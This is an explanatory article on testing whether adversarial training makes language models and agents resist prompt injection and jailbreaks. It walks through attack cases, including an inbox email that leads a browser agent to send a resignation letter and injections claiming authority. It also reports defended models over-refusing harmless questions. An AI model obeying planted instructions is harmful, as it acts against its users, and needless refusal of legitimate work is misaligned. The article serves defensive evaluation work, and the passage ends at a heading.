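# Measuring whether adversarial training data makes AI models more robust

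## What adversarial training data is and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training data consists of examples built to make an AI model fail, each paired with the correct behaviour or with a reward for it. Developers add such examples to training to make a model more robust, meaning better able to keep its intended behaviour when someone tries to make it fail. The practice developed in work on image classifiers in the 2010s. Companies now apply it to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots and AI assistants, and often report afterwards that the new model is harder to attack. The usual evidence is a fall in the share of attacks that succeed. That share can fall for several reasons, so such reports need careful testing.

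The best-known example comes from images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, shifted the pixels of a photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. A person sees no difference, but GoogLeNet, an image classifier, changed its answer from "panda" to "gibbon". The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the picture with both labels.

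The consequences can be more serious with an office assistant. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack on Atlas, a web browser with a built-in AI agent that reads pages and acts for the user. The attacker plants an email in the user's inbox instructing the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email while working, treats the instruction as genuine and sends the resignation letter instead.

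This second attack is a prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow instructions from a source with no authority to give them. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and their input gets the model to give help it was trained to refuse. The difference affects what counts as correct behaviour. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a refusal is enough against a jailbreak. An agent facing an injection has to ignore the planted instruction and still use the rest of the email to finish the user's task.

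### Where the examples come from

For images, a computer can calculate the attack. Goodfellow and colleagues' method works out, for each pixel, whether lightening or darkening it would increase the classifier's error, then changes every pixel by the same small amount in its harmful direction. When they trained a network for handwritten digits on such images, its error rate on new images altered this way fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Calculating the changes mattered more than merely disturbing the images, since networks trained with random noise of similar size still got 86.2% or 90.4% of the altered images wrong.

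Developers can calculate attacks on language models in a similar way. One method searches for a string of tokens (words and word fragments) to append to a request. Another keeps the text unchanged and shifts the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. Embedding shifts take little compute, but *MIXAT* (2025) notes that most don't correspond to any text that someone could type.

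People also write attacks by hand. Companies employ red-teamers to attack a model before outsiders do, and they collect attacks that real users have tried on their products. These attacks are realistic but limited in number. Having a second language model write attacks is cheaper. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) used such a model while training OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to put its operator's instructions above a user's. Within a fixed number of test calls, the attacking model proposed a message, received a grading program's result showing whether GPT-5-Mini had broken its rule, and revised the message. The researchers then trained GPT-5-Mini on the final version.

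Developers can also train the attacking model itself by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Here the attacker earns a reward for successful attacks. OpenAI built such an attacker for Atlas. It could try a candidate injection in a simulator, read a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and improve the injection before submitting it. In self-play, the attacker and the models it attacks train at the same time. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) used self-play at large scale.

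### How the examples enter training

To train a model on an attack, the developer has to add a signal about what the model should have done. There are three common ways to do this.

With supervised examples, the developer supplies the right answer and trains the model to reproduce it. In the version He et al. describe for agents, the developer records what the model does on a clean version of the task, plants an injection in the data, and trains the model to take the same actions. StruQ, an early defence against prompt injection, follows this approach.

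Preference pairs contain a good answer and a bad one, and training makes the good answer more likely relative to the bad one. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless example. The user asks for a program that finds the prime numbers in a range, and the accompanying data, whose instructions the model should not follow, contains a demand for an anagram of "fire". The good answer is the program, and the bad answer is "rife".

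When developers use rewards, they don't write answers; the model attempts the task and receives a score for each attempt. In the version by He and colleagues, an attempt under attack scores 1 if the agent completes the user's task without carrying out the injected one, and 0 otherwise. An agent that obeys the attacker therefore gets the same score as one that ignores the attacker but gives up halfway, although the two failures call for different corrections.

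### The min-max objective

Much of the theory behind these methods goes back to Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an input, such as a photograph, and y is its correct label. The attacker's change to the input is δ, and Δ is the set of all changes the attacker may make, such as those that alter no pixel by more than a fixed amount. The model f has parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts, and f_θ(x + δ) is its output on the altered input. The loss L measures how wrong that output is compared with y, and E is the average over the data.

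The inner maximum represents the attacker's problem of finding the permitted change to each input that does the most damage. The developer then has to choose the parameters that minimize the average of this worst-case damage, which is the outer minimum. The set of permitted changes, Δ, specifies part of the threat model, which describes what attackers want, what they know, what they can change and what resources they have. A model that solves the problem for one Δ may still fail against changes outside it.

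The formula is appealing because if the worst-case loss is close to zero for every input, no permitted change fools the model, including changes nobody has thought of yet. This guarantee holds only if the search for the inner maximum finds the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues could not prove that their search did, but when they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, the resulting losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is fairly good evidence that, for small changes to images, a search guided by the classifier's own gradients comes close to the worst case.

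Nothing comparable exists for text, because a token can only be replaced by another token, not shifted slightly in a useful direction as a pixel can. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) describes the search for the best string to append as a combinatorial problem with exponentially many solutions. A string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10^100 forms, and an attacker may also rewrite the whole request. Even a rough search takes a lot of compute. Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,570 passes through the model for one attack string in R2D2, an early method that trained on text attacks, compared with 20 for an embedding shift.

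Developers therefore replace the maximum with the worst attack they can find with the resources they have. Chen and colleagues had an attacking model propose eight injections per training example, kept the one that came closest to success, and repeated this for 30 rounds. They used the best of these 240 attempts in place of the maximum. The average is also approximated, because training covers a finite list of requests rather than everything people might ask. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that this gap is why adversarially trained models can still fail when someone translates a harmful request or puts it in the past tense.

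These substitutions remove the guarantee. Training shows that the model can handle a sample of attacks, but its resistance to other attacks has to be measured. That resistance can vary greatly between attacks, even for the same model. *MIXAT* reports results for a version of Meta's Llama 3 trained on embedding shifts. One published text attack succeeded against it in none of the test cases, and another succeeded in 70%.

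### Attack success rate and robust accuracy

The usual measure of robustness for language models is the attack success rate, the share of attacked cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. Suppose a tester prepares ten emails with hidden instructions and runs an office assistant once on each. If the assistant carries out the instruction in six cases, the attack success rate is 60% with one attempt per email. The developer then trains the assistant on adversarial data, and the tester repeats the test. The assistant now carries out the instruction in two cases, so the rate has fallen to 20%.

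An attack success rate of 20% can be compared with other rates only if the number of attempts is known. A real attacker can send more than one email, so a tester might allow five versions of each email and count a case as a success for the attacker if any of them works. The same trained assistant that fails in 20% of cases at one attempt might then fail in 50% at five attempts. Wallace and colleagues also score a case as a success when at least one attack works.

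For classifiers, the usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still labels correctly under attack. If a classifier labels nine out of ten photographs correctly, but only four after an attacker alters all ten, its robust accuracy is 40%. A tester who excludes the photograph it got wrong before the attack will report an attack success rate of five out of nine, or 56%, rather than 60%. Mądry and colleagues reported robust accuracy above 89% on handwritten digits, and 46% on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, against the strongest attacks in their tests.

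### Four explanations for a lower rate

When the assistant's attack success rate falls from 60% to 20%, the training may have worked, but the fall has four possible explanations. More than one can be true of the same model.

The model may have learned a general defence, such as treating the contents of an email as information and never as orders. There are results that point this way. Chen and colleagues generated their training attacks with one search method and tested the model against three others. The average success rate was 10.5%, compared with 89.6% for the same base model with Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence whose training data came from a fixed template. (Two of the attack methods had up to 800 attempts per case, and the third had ten.)

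A model that had only memorised its training emails would show the same fall if the test emails resembled them. Wallace and colleagues warn that models quickly overfit to the attack patterns in small datasets. A large dataset is not necessarily safer, because it may contain few attack strategies, meaning the underlying ways in which attacks work. An attacking model rewarded only for success tends to find one strategy that works and repeat it in new words. Training on thousands of these rewordings may fix only one weakness, according to He and colleagues.

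A third possibility is that the model now refuses too much, a problem researchers call over-refusal. An assistant that stops work whenever an email contains a command will have an attack success rate of zero, even if it also abandons half of its legitimate tasks. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested for this by placing two harmless exam questions in one prompt. In one of their comparisons, Llama 3 refused the second question 4% of the time before defensive training with StruQ and 90% of the time afterwards, probably because the attacks in the training data tended to come late in the prompt and the model learned to reject whatever appeared there.

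Finally, a low attack success rate may reflect weak attacks rather than a robust model. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, static attacks, which are written in advance and replayed unchanged, succeeded against the Meta-SecAlign model in only 1.8% of cases. When an attacker could refine each attack over as many as 800 attempts, the rate for the same model was 89.1%.

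## Stating the claim and comparing with a model trained without the data

A developer who claims that a model is "harder to attack" has to specify the attacker and the comparison model before anyone can test the claim.

### Four claims of rising strength

The weakest claim is that the model resists the attacks in its training data. Suppose a developer trained an office assistant on 1,000 emails with hidden instructions. A tester can check the claim by sending the assistant the same emails. A model that memorised them will pass, so a good result shows only that the training had some effect. A bad result is more informative, because an assistant that still obeys the hidden instructions in its training emails is unlikely to resist new ones.

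A stronger claim is that the model resists new attacks from the same source. To test this, the red team or attacking model that wrote the training emails writes another 1,000. Guo and colleagues made such a test set for GPT-5-Mini by running their attack generator again on tasks they had kept out of training. These attacks have new wording but may well use the same strategies as the training attacks.

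A still stronger claim is that the model resists new attack strategies. If every training email posed as a notice from the IT department, testing this claim requires emails that work in some other way. Protection often transfers poorly to new strategies. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports tests on models that score text, such as those that rank search results. Training against swapped words or shifted embeddings did not reliably protect these models from inserted content. Training on inserted content protected them from that attack but typically helped less against the others.

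The strongest claim is that the model resists attackers who adapt to it. As He and colleagues point out, researchers use "adaptive" for two abilities, knowing how the defence works and refining an attack by querying the defended model. A developer who claims robustness to adaptive attackers should specify which of these the attackers had. Many developers hope to achieve this robustness by training on a variety of existing attacks. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), such defences rest on the premise that robustness to a diverse set of attacks will extend to unseen ones.

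The claim about adaptive attackers in principle includes the weaker claims, since an adaptive attacker can reuse an old email. But a tester runs one particular search for attacks, and that search can miss an attack that a fixed list contains. It therefore makes sense to test the weaker claims too, which takes much less work.

### What the threat model fixes

Testing any of these claims requires a threat model that specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget. The table gives an example for the office assistant. In every row, the attacker's goal is to make the assistant forward a confidential file to an outside address, and the attacker can write the text of one incoming email.

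| Claim | What the attacker knows | Access to the trained model | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resists the attacks in its training data | Nothing about the trained model | None | One replay of each training email |
| Resists new attacks from the same source | What worked on the model before training | None | One attempt with each new email |
| Resists new attack strategies | What has worked on other models | None | One attempt with each new email |
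| Resists attackers who adapt | How the developer trained the model | Repeated queries, with the result of each | 800 attempts per task |

Published threat models go into more detail. In GPT-Red's threat model, Wallace and colleagues let the attacker change a single tool response, such as one search result, or a small set of unprivileged files. The attacker usually sees the user's latest message and the original text at the point of attack. It can query the defended model a limited number of times, and sometimes it also sees that model's full record of actions and token probabilities. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks these rules.

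Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the user's request, the surrounding data and the format in which the model receives them, but has no access to the model's weights. They also assume that every piece of input the agent receives is correctly labelled as trusted or untrusted. If an office assistant's software wrongly labels an email as trusted, the reported success rates don't apply to attacks in that email.

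Because of such differences, a comparison between two models means little unless the tester attacks both under the same threat model.

### The effect as a difference between two models

Once the threat model is fixed, the effect of the adversarial data is the difference between two attack success rates:

effect(A, B) = ASR_control(A, B) − ASR_trained(A, B)

Here A is the attacker, B is the attack budget, and ASR is the attack success rate. The control model is a model trained in the same way but without the adversarial data under test. A positive effect means that the data made attacks less successful. (For a classifier's robust accuracy, the order of subtraction is reversed, because higher is better.)

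Chen and colleagues used AgentDojo, a set of tasks for agents that use tools, to test the open-weight language model Qwen3.6-27B with and without Meta-SecAlign training. A static attack succeeded in 26.9% of cases against the original model and 2.2% against the trained one, an effect of 24.7 percentage points. When the attacker could refine each injection over 800 attempts, the rates were 81.3% and 78.8%, an effect of 2.5 points. A developer could truthfully publish either figure, so a claim about the effect has to state the type of attacker and how many attempts it had.

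When the attacker adapts, A stands for a procedure rather than a fixed set of attacks, so the tester has to run the whole procedure separately against each model. Chen and colleagues did this with PISmith, an attack that uses a language model trained to write injections. They trained a separate attacker for every model they tested. A tester who develops attacks on the control model and reuses them on the trained model gives the trained model an unfair advantage.

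It is best to publish both models' attack success rates as well as the difference between them. Developers often prefer ratios, and a drop from 2% to 0.2% is a tenfold reduction but an effect of only 1.8 percentage points. The difference can also mislead when the attack budget is large, because the attacker may succeed in every case against both models. The measured effect is then zero, even if the trained model took far more attempts to break. Testing at several budgets avoids this problem.

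### Experimental arms, computing power and seeds

A good test of adversarial data compares three versions of the training, which researchers call arms. The first adds no data, the second adds ordinary data (similar tasks without attacks), and the third adds the same amount of adversarial data.

Developers often leave out the comparison model trained on ordinary data, but it matters because extra training of any kind can change how a model responds to attacks. For example, training an office assistant on a thousand ordinary emails, each with an example of the right response, might teach it to keep to the user's task and so ignore more injections. Only improvement beyond what the ordinary data produces should be attributed to the attacks in the training data.

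In Guo and colleagues' work, human red-teamers who could refine their attacks succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against the version with adversarial training. They made more attempts per task on the trained version (52 on average, compared with 33), so a lack of effort doesn't explain the fall. However, the additional training also included some ordinary tasks, such as writing and using tools. The 24.5-point fall therefore measures the effect of all the additional training, and without a version trained on ordinary tasks alone, we can't tell how much of it came from the adversarial examples.

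The arms should also use the same amount of computing power, measured either by training steps or by total computation, including the search for attacks. Matching training steps shows whether adversarial examples are better than ordinary ones, while matching total computation shows whether they are better by enough to justify the search. The two measures can differ a lot. Chen and colleagues needed 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model while searching for attacks. Reusing saved attacks, they trained the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model in 7 hours on 8 of the same processors.

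Finally, each arm needs several random seeds. A seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the training examples. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested how much seeds matter in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets, then gave each model the same safety training under two seeds. They measured how often each of the resulting 150 models, all with a billion parameters, failed to refuse about 3,200 jailbreak prompts.

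The choice of dataset explained 49% of the variance in this failure rate between models, the pretraining run explained 32%, and the safety training seed explained 19%. When Chang and colleagues compared two datasets using one model from each, 23.4% of comparisons put the datasets in a different order from the averages of all six models per dataset. As an estimate of the failure rate for its dataset, a single model's result had a standard error of 3.44 percentage points. Averaging three pretraining runs reduced this to 1.99.

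The difference between two single models is noisier still, with a standard error of about 4.9 points (3.44 times the square root of 2). With one control model and one trained model, a three-point effect could easily be luck, but a 60-point effect could not. The exact figures may not carry over to adversarial data, because they come from small models that differed in their pretraining data. But a developer who reports an effect of a few points should report results from several seeds, ideally with a confidence interval.

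### Two early experiments with human attackers

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) made one of the most careful comparisons between adversarial and ordinary data. The task was to read a short passage and mark the words that answer a question. They randomly assigned the question writers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, an early language model, another tried to fool a similar model called ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions with no model to fool.

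All three groups worked from the same pool of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, wrote five questions per passage and received the same base pay. Writers trying to fool a model also earned a bonus of 15 cents for each success. People who volunteer to fool a model may write different questions even without one. Because the writers were assigned to groups at random, any systematic difference between the groups' questions comes from the presence of the model and the bonus.

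The researchers then built training sets of equal size. For each passage, they counted the questions that had fooled the model and put them in one set. They filled a second set with the same number of questions chosen at random from those written by the group trying to fool the model, and a third with the same number of ordinary questions. The sets built around BERT had about 11,300 training questions each, and those built around ELECTRA had over 14,000. They trained BERT, ELECTRA and a third model, RoBERTa, on every set and ran each experiment ten times.

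Adversarial training data usually helped on other adversarial questions. A RoBERTa model trained on questions that fooled BERT gave exactly the right answer 21.9% of the time on a test set that other researchers had written to fool RoBERTa, compared with 12.8% when trained on ordinary data. One exception was ELECTRA, which did no better on such tests after training on questions written to fool it.

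On 12 question-answering datasets from other domains, adversarial data usually hurt. For BERT, ordinary data gave significantly better results on nine of the 12, and by more than ten percentage points on six of them. On the biomedical dataset BioASQ, BERT answered 35.1% of questions exactly right after training on ordinary data and 23.5% after training on the questions that had fooled it. The main exception was DROP, which is itself an adversarial dataset. The gaps shrank when the researchers mixed the new questions with the 23,100 that BERT had originally trained on.

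The likely reason is that the bonus changed what people asked about. BERT seems to have been good at dates, so people trying to fool it asked about other things. In samples of 1,130 questions, 148 ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 that fooled BERT. Training on the questions that fooled BERT therefore gives a model fewer examples of a common type of question. Training on a random selection of all the questions written to fool BERT also typically gave better results than training only on those that succeeded.

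Kaushik and colleagues' tables also show how misleading a comparison can be without a model trained on added ordinary questions. The original BERT answered none of the held-out adversarial questions exactly right, because they were chosen for having fooled it. After the researchers added adversarial questions to its training data, it got 39.9% right. In a before-and-after comparison, all 39.9 points would appear to come from the adversarial data. But adding the same number of ordinary questions instead raised the score to 33.4%, so the adversarial content accounts for 6.5 points.

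Part of the apparent gain comes from the way the test questions were chosen. A BERT model trained on only half of the original data still scored 8.4% on them. The questions were hard for one particular copy of BERT, and another copy happened to get some of them right. Similarly, if a tester collects jailbreaks because they succeeded against the control model, that model will look worse than it would on a fresh set.

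Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, got a better result for adversarial data by collecting it for much longer. The task was to judge whether a sentence follows from a paragraph. They compared three ways of collecting sentences, in which people wrote them without a model, tried to fool a fixed model, or tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round on all the data so far. Each method ran for 20 rounds of 550 sentences, and the researchers trained the final models with five seeds.

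The test set consisted of about 1,000 sentences that experts had written without a model. Training on ordinary data gave the highest accuracy for the first four rounds, but that accuracy then levelled off. By round 20, the model trained on data from the updated arm made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. Its accuracy was 84.4%, which implies about 79% for the model trained on ordinary data. People scored 93.2%. Each adversarial sentence cost about twice as much as an ordinary one.

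Again, most of the improvement over the starting point came from ordinary data. ALBERT, which was not used to collect the data, scored 69.1% before training on any of the new sentences. It scored 83.1% after training on the ordinary sentences and 85.8% after training on those from the updated arm.

Wallace, Williams and colleagues suggest that their result was better than that of Kaushik and colleagues because they collected multiple rounds of data instead of one. If the model never changes, people can keep earning bonuses with the same trick, but retraining it forces them to find new ones. Sentences from the arm with an updated model were indeed more varied and complex. But this can't be the whole explanation, because data from the arm with a fixed model also beat ordinary data by the end.

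The tests also differed. Wallace, Williams and colleagues trained and tested on the same ten paragraphs, with about 700 training examples for each, while Kaushik and colleagues had about three questions per passage and tested on unrelated datasets. When Wallace, Williams and colleagues tried two outside datasets, HANS and MNLI, all their arms did about as well as the starting model. So neither group found a general benefit outside the domain of the adversarial data. Kaushik and colleagues found harm, and Wallace, Williams and colleagues found no change, perhaps because their starting model had already had a lot of ordinary training.

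Both experiments are now mainly of historical interest as evidence about models, because they used small models and the attackers were trying to get wrong answers rather than stolen files or forbidden instructions. Their use of equal-sized ordinary datasets is still worth copying.

### Recent comparisons

Chen and colleagues provide the most useful recent comparison for prompt injection. They started from Meta-SecAlign and first replaced only its template injections with ones found by search. Then they also changed the loss to their own version, SecPO. The table gives the success rates of their three test attacks. Genetic and TAP had up to 800 attempts per case, and PISmith had ten.

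| Model and attack | Template injections | Searched injections | Searched injections and SecPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Genetic | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TAP | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PISmith | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, Genetic | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, TAP | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PISmith | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

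For Qwen under the Genetic attack, the new injections account for 32.8 points of the fall from 93.7% to 13.3%, and the new loss accounts for the other 47.6. Without the middle column, a reader might credit the better data with the whole fall. The split between data and loss depends on the order of the changes, since any benefit that requires both counts towards whichever came second.

Chen and colleagues also used another team's training method, SecOPD, with two datasets that were identical apart from the injections. The Genetic attack succeeded against Qwen in 86.7% of cases after training with the original injections and in 34.4% after training with the searched ones. On DTaP, a set of realistic agent tasks with fixed attacks, the attack success rate fell from 48.4% to 15.5%. The model's scores on science and mathematics tests hardly changed.

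The tables give one figure per arm with no spread across seeds, but a gap of 50 points is too large to come from seed differences of the size that Chang and colleagues found. The experiments compare weak attacks with strong ones, and they are good evidence that stronger attacks make better training data. But no arm was trained on the same tasks without injections, so we can't tell how much ordinary training would have achieved.

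Two more comparisons vary the source of the attacks. In a controlled experiment for GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues trained defending models against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model that wrote attacks without testing them, a fixed model that could test and refine them, and a model that kept learning through self-play. The learning attacker produced the most robust defenders on held-out tests, but training that attacker takes extra computing power. In the second comparison, by He and colleagues, the same base models were trained on two attack collections, and the collection from the more successful attacker usually gave the weaker defence.

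### Why successive releases do not isolate the data

Companies more often compare a new product with an older one. But a new release usually also differs from the last in its pretraining, ordinary training tasks, other safety training and sometimes the software around it. Any of these could explain a lower attack success rate.

The older release may also have been trained on some similar attacks. Wallace and colleagues compare GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.1, but OpenAI had been using attacks from precursors of GPT-Red in training since GPT-5.2, so the comparison covers several generations of attack data along with everything else that changed. Using GPT-5.5 as the control would reduce the number of other changes, but it would also hide part of the benefit, because GPT-5.5 had already trained on earlier attacks of this kind.

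Researchers can sometimes test a rival explanation separately. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak robustness, tests whether newer models do better on HarmBench, a public jailbreak benchmark, because they saw it in training. The researchers trained two older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, directly on the benchmark. Both became more robust but remained well behind the newest models, so exposure to the benchmark is probably not the main reason newer models do better. The review credits better data selection, several stages of safety training and red-teaming, but the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these from one another or from differences in the underlying models.

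### Cheaper substitutes for full retraining

The ideal control for a commercial model would be a second copy trained from scratch without the adversarial data. Few developers will pay for that. Even a 7-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, can take about 15,000 GPU-hours to pretrain, according to figures that Chang and colleagues cite. There are three common substitutes.

The developer can start every arm of the experiment from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model, and give each arm different data from then on. Chen and colleagues' comparisons work this way. Because all arms share one pretraining run, differences between pretraining runs can't be mistaken for an effect of the data. But if the checkpoint has already had adversarial training, the experiment measures only the effect of adding more.

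The result may also be specific to that checkpoint. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) took an early checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, and continued pretraining it on different texts in separate branches. When every branch then received identical further training, their tendency to refuse fell by different amounts. Similarly, Chang and colleagues found that the most effective of 91 jailbreak templates on one model was still the most effective in 67% of cases when only the seed of the safety training changed, but in just 27% when the pretraining run changed. Repeating the experiment from two or three checkpoints would show whether the result is stable.

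Another option is to run all the arms on a smaller proxy model. This takes less compute, so it's easier to run several seeds, but the size of the effect may not carry over to the full model. A proxy is therefore more useful for choosing between datasets than for predicting a success rate. In Chen and colleagues' table, replacing the template injections with searched ones cut the Genetic attack's success rate by 59.9 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 32.8 points for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen. Someone who had tested only the smaller model would have expected nearly twice the benefit that the larger one showed. Model size may not explain the difference, because the models come from different families and the searched injections had been optimised against Llama.

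A test of the full training recipe can't show what each data source contributes, so the developer can also remove one source and keep the rest. Guo and colleagues did this with the part of their data that teaches GPT-5-Mini not to refuse harmless requests. Without it, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score on tests for over-refusal fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

Removing a data source to measure its effect works less well when sources overlap. Suppose a developer trains an AI office assistant on two collections of malicious emails that use much the same strategies. Removing either one may change nothing, because the other still covers those strategies, and the developer could wrongly conclude that both are useless. To find out whether they help, the developer has to remove both together, and should replace them with ordinary emails so that the amount of training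 stays the same.

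## Checking what the adversarial data covers

An audit of the data can show how many strategies a collection of attacks contains, which can't be determined from the number of attacks alone. Most of the audit can happen before any training.

### Checking individual examples

An audit should confirm that each attack works against the model the developer is about to train. If the office assistant already ignores a malicious email, training on that email probably adds little. He et al. saved an attack for training only after the model, before adversarial training, had carried out the injected task in a simulated environment. Many models choose their words partly at random, so a single success can be a fluke. It's worth rerunning a sample of the attacks to see how often they succeed.

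The target answers need checking too, because a model trained on supervised examples copies their mistakes. He and colleagues used recordings of attack-free runs as targets and kept only those in which the agent finished the job. This filter matters for weak models such as Qwen3-4B, a small open model in their study, which finishes only 62% of AgentDojo's tasks when nobody is attacking it.

For jailbreaks, the usual training target is a refusal. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) describes a dataset that pairs every attack prompt with the same canned refusal. That refusal is correct only if the prompt asks for something harmful, and automatic rewriting can change what a prompt asks for. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to disguise harmful requests and to make harmless ones look suspicious.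 When it trained against a fixed defender, its success rate stayed high, but eventually only about half of its rewrites kept the intent of the original. A developer who labelled those rewrites by the original requests would teach the model being trained to resist attacks to refuse some harmless questions and answer some harmful ones. Labels should therefore be based on the rewritten prompts, and a person should check a sample.

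The next step is to remove near-duplicates. A common method converts each attack to an embedding and groups attacks whose embeddings are close together. Names, addresses and account numbers should be masked first, because otherwise copies of one attack aimed at different targets will look like different attacks. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) masked the attacker's goal for this reason before comparing texts. Removing duplicates stops one popular attack from dominating the training and lowers the risk that copies of an attack end up in both the training set and the test set.

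### Grouping attacks by strategy

Even without near-duplicates, a collection may contain only a few strategies. Sorting the attacks into a fixed list of categories is one way to check. Damianakis and Psounis use a taxonomy called PIAtlas, which classifies prompt injections by how the text is constructed, for example, whether it imitates a trusted source or gives a social reason to comply. Their version has six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. They measure coverage as the fraction of these categories in which at least one attack succeeded.

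To assign the labels, the researchers gave each text to a language model in three separate calls, without revealing which attacker wrote it, and accepted a label when at least two calls agreed on it. They also built a small reference set, in which one researcher settled the disagreements. Measured against this set, 89% of the sub-technique labels from a single call were correct, and a single call found 87% of the labels in the set.

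One attacker can succeed much more often than another while covering fewer techniques. Climbing the Hill, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, succeeded on 84.1% of AgentDojo tasks against the open model Qwen3.6-35B. AutoPI, which works through the taxonomy category by category, succeeded on 42.9% with the same computing power. But in longer runs, Climbing the Hill's successful attacks covered only 21 of the 34 techniques, compared with 31 for AutoPI. Over 99% of Climbing the Hill's successes in those runs contained a claim of authority.

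Larger collections tend to cover more categories by chance, so a fair comparison uses equal numbers of attacks. With 98 successful attacks each, AutoPI covered an average of 22.9 techniques and Climbing the Hill covered 16.5. AutoPI has an advantage because it writes its attacks from the same taxonomy that defines the score. Hiding the source of each text from the labelling model removes only part of that advantage.

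A list of writing techniques also doesn't show where an attack appears. Damianakis and Psounis cite a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Training the model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions planted in text a user had pasted. An audit should also count attacks by location and by other features that matter to the claim, such as the attacker's goal and the language.

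### Looking for overlap with the test set

A search for matching text easily finds exact copies shared by the training and test sets. Finding reworded copies requires the same masking and clustering used to find near-duplicates. Attack strategies that appear in both sets are harder to spot, and they can make a test of "unseen" attacks much easier than it sounds.

In an earlier study, for example, the PIPETTE researchers trained Qwen3-4B on a mixture of fixed templates and attacks from RL-Hammer, a generator that learns by reinforcement learning (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*). They then tested it on five held-out families of static attacks. The average attack success rate fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, which looks like good protection against new attacks.

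However, RL-Hammer's attacks had clustered on two templates, and both were among the five held-out families. On InjecAgent, one of the other three families, the attack success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The average therefore mixes attacks that resemble the training data with attacks that don't, so a tester should report the two groups separately.

Training and test data can also overlap in their tasks and tools. In the PIPETTE study, He and colleagues trained on tasks from AgentDyn and tested on AgentDojo, which AgentDyn extends. No individual task appears in both, but they share tools for email, calendars, banking and files, and some of the attackers' goals are similar, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Good results on AgentDojo are therefore weaker evidence about agents with unfamiliar tools.

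### A larger collection and a weaker defence

The main experiment in the PIPETTE study tests the assumption that a more successful attack generator produces better training data. The researchers ran two generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 AgentDyn tasks and saved every attack that worked.

PISmith compromised 68.75% of the tasks at least once against Qwen3-4B and supplied 7,132 attacks, while RL-Hammer compromised 33.39% and supplied 4,282. Their results were closer against Llama 3.1 8B, where PISmith compromised 27.32% of the tasks and supplied 1,783 attacks, and RL-Hammer compromised 25.18% and supplied 1,671.

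The researchers then trained both models on each collection, once with supervised examples and once with reinforcement learning. They tested the trained models on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attacks that neither generator had supplied. ChatInject is a static attack that imitates the markers separating speakers in a chat. TAP and Genetic could refine an attack over about 250 attempts per task. The table gives the highest of the three success rates.

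| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% |

The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four settings. (Supervised training gave lower rates throughout, but it also did more damage to the models' performance on ordinary tasks.)

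Most of the evidence comes from the first row, where attacks succeeded on 19 of the 40 tasks in one case and 11 in the other, a gap that chance might still explain. The other three gaps are one or two tasks each. This is not enough to conclude that PISmith's attacks make worse training data in general. But its 2,850 extra attacks against Qwen3-4B brought no clear benefit, which is surprising if the model learns something new from each successful attack.

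He and colleagues think this is probably because PISmith used the same few strategies on more tasks. Its 7,132 attacks came from 385 compromised tasks, or about 19 per task, so many of them could be repetitive.

### How the Explainability Score measures coverage

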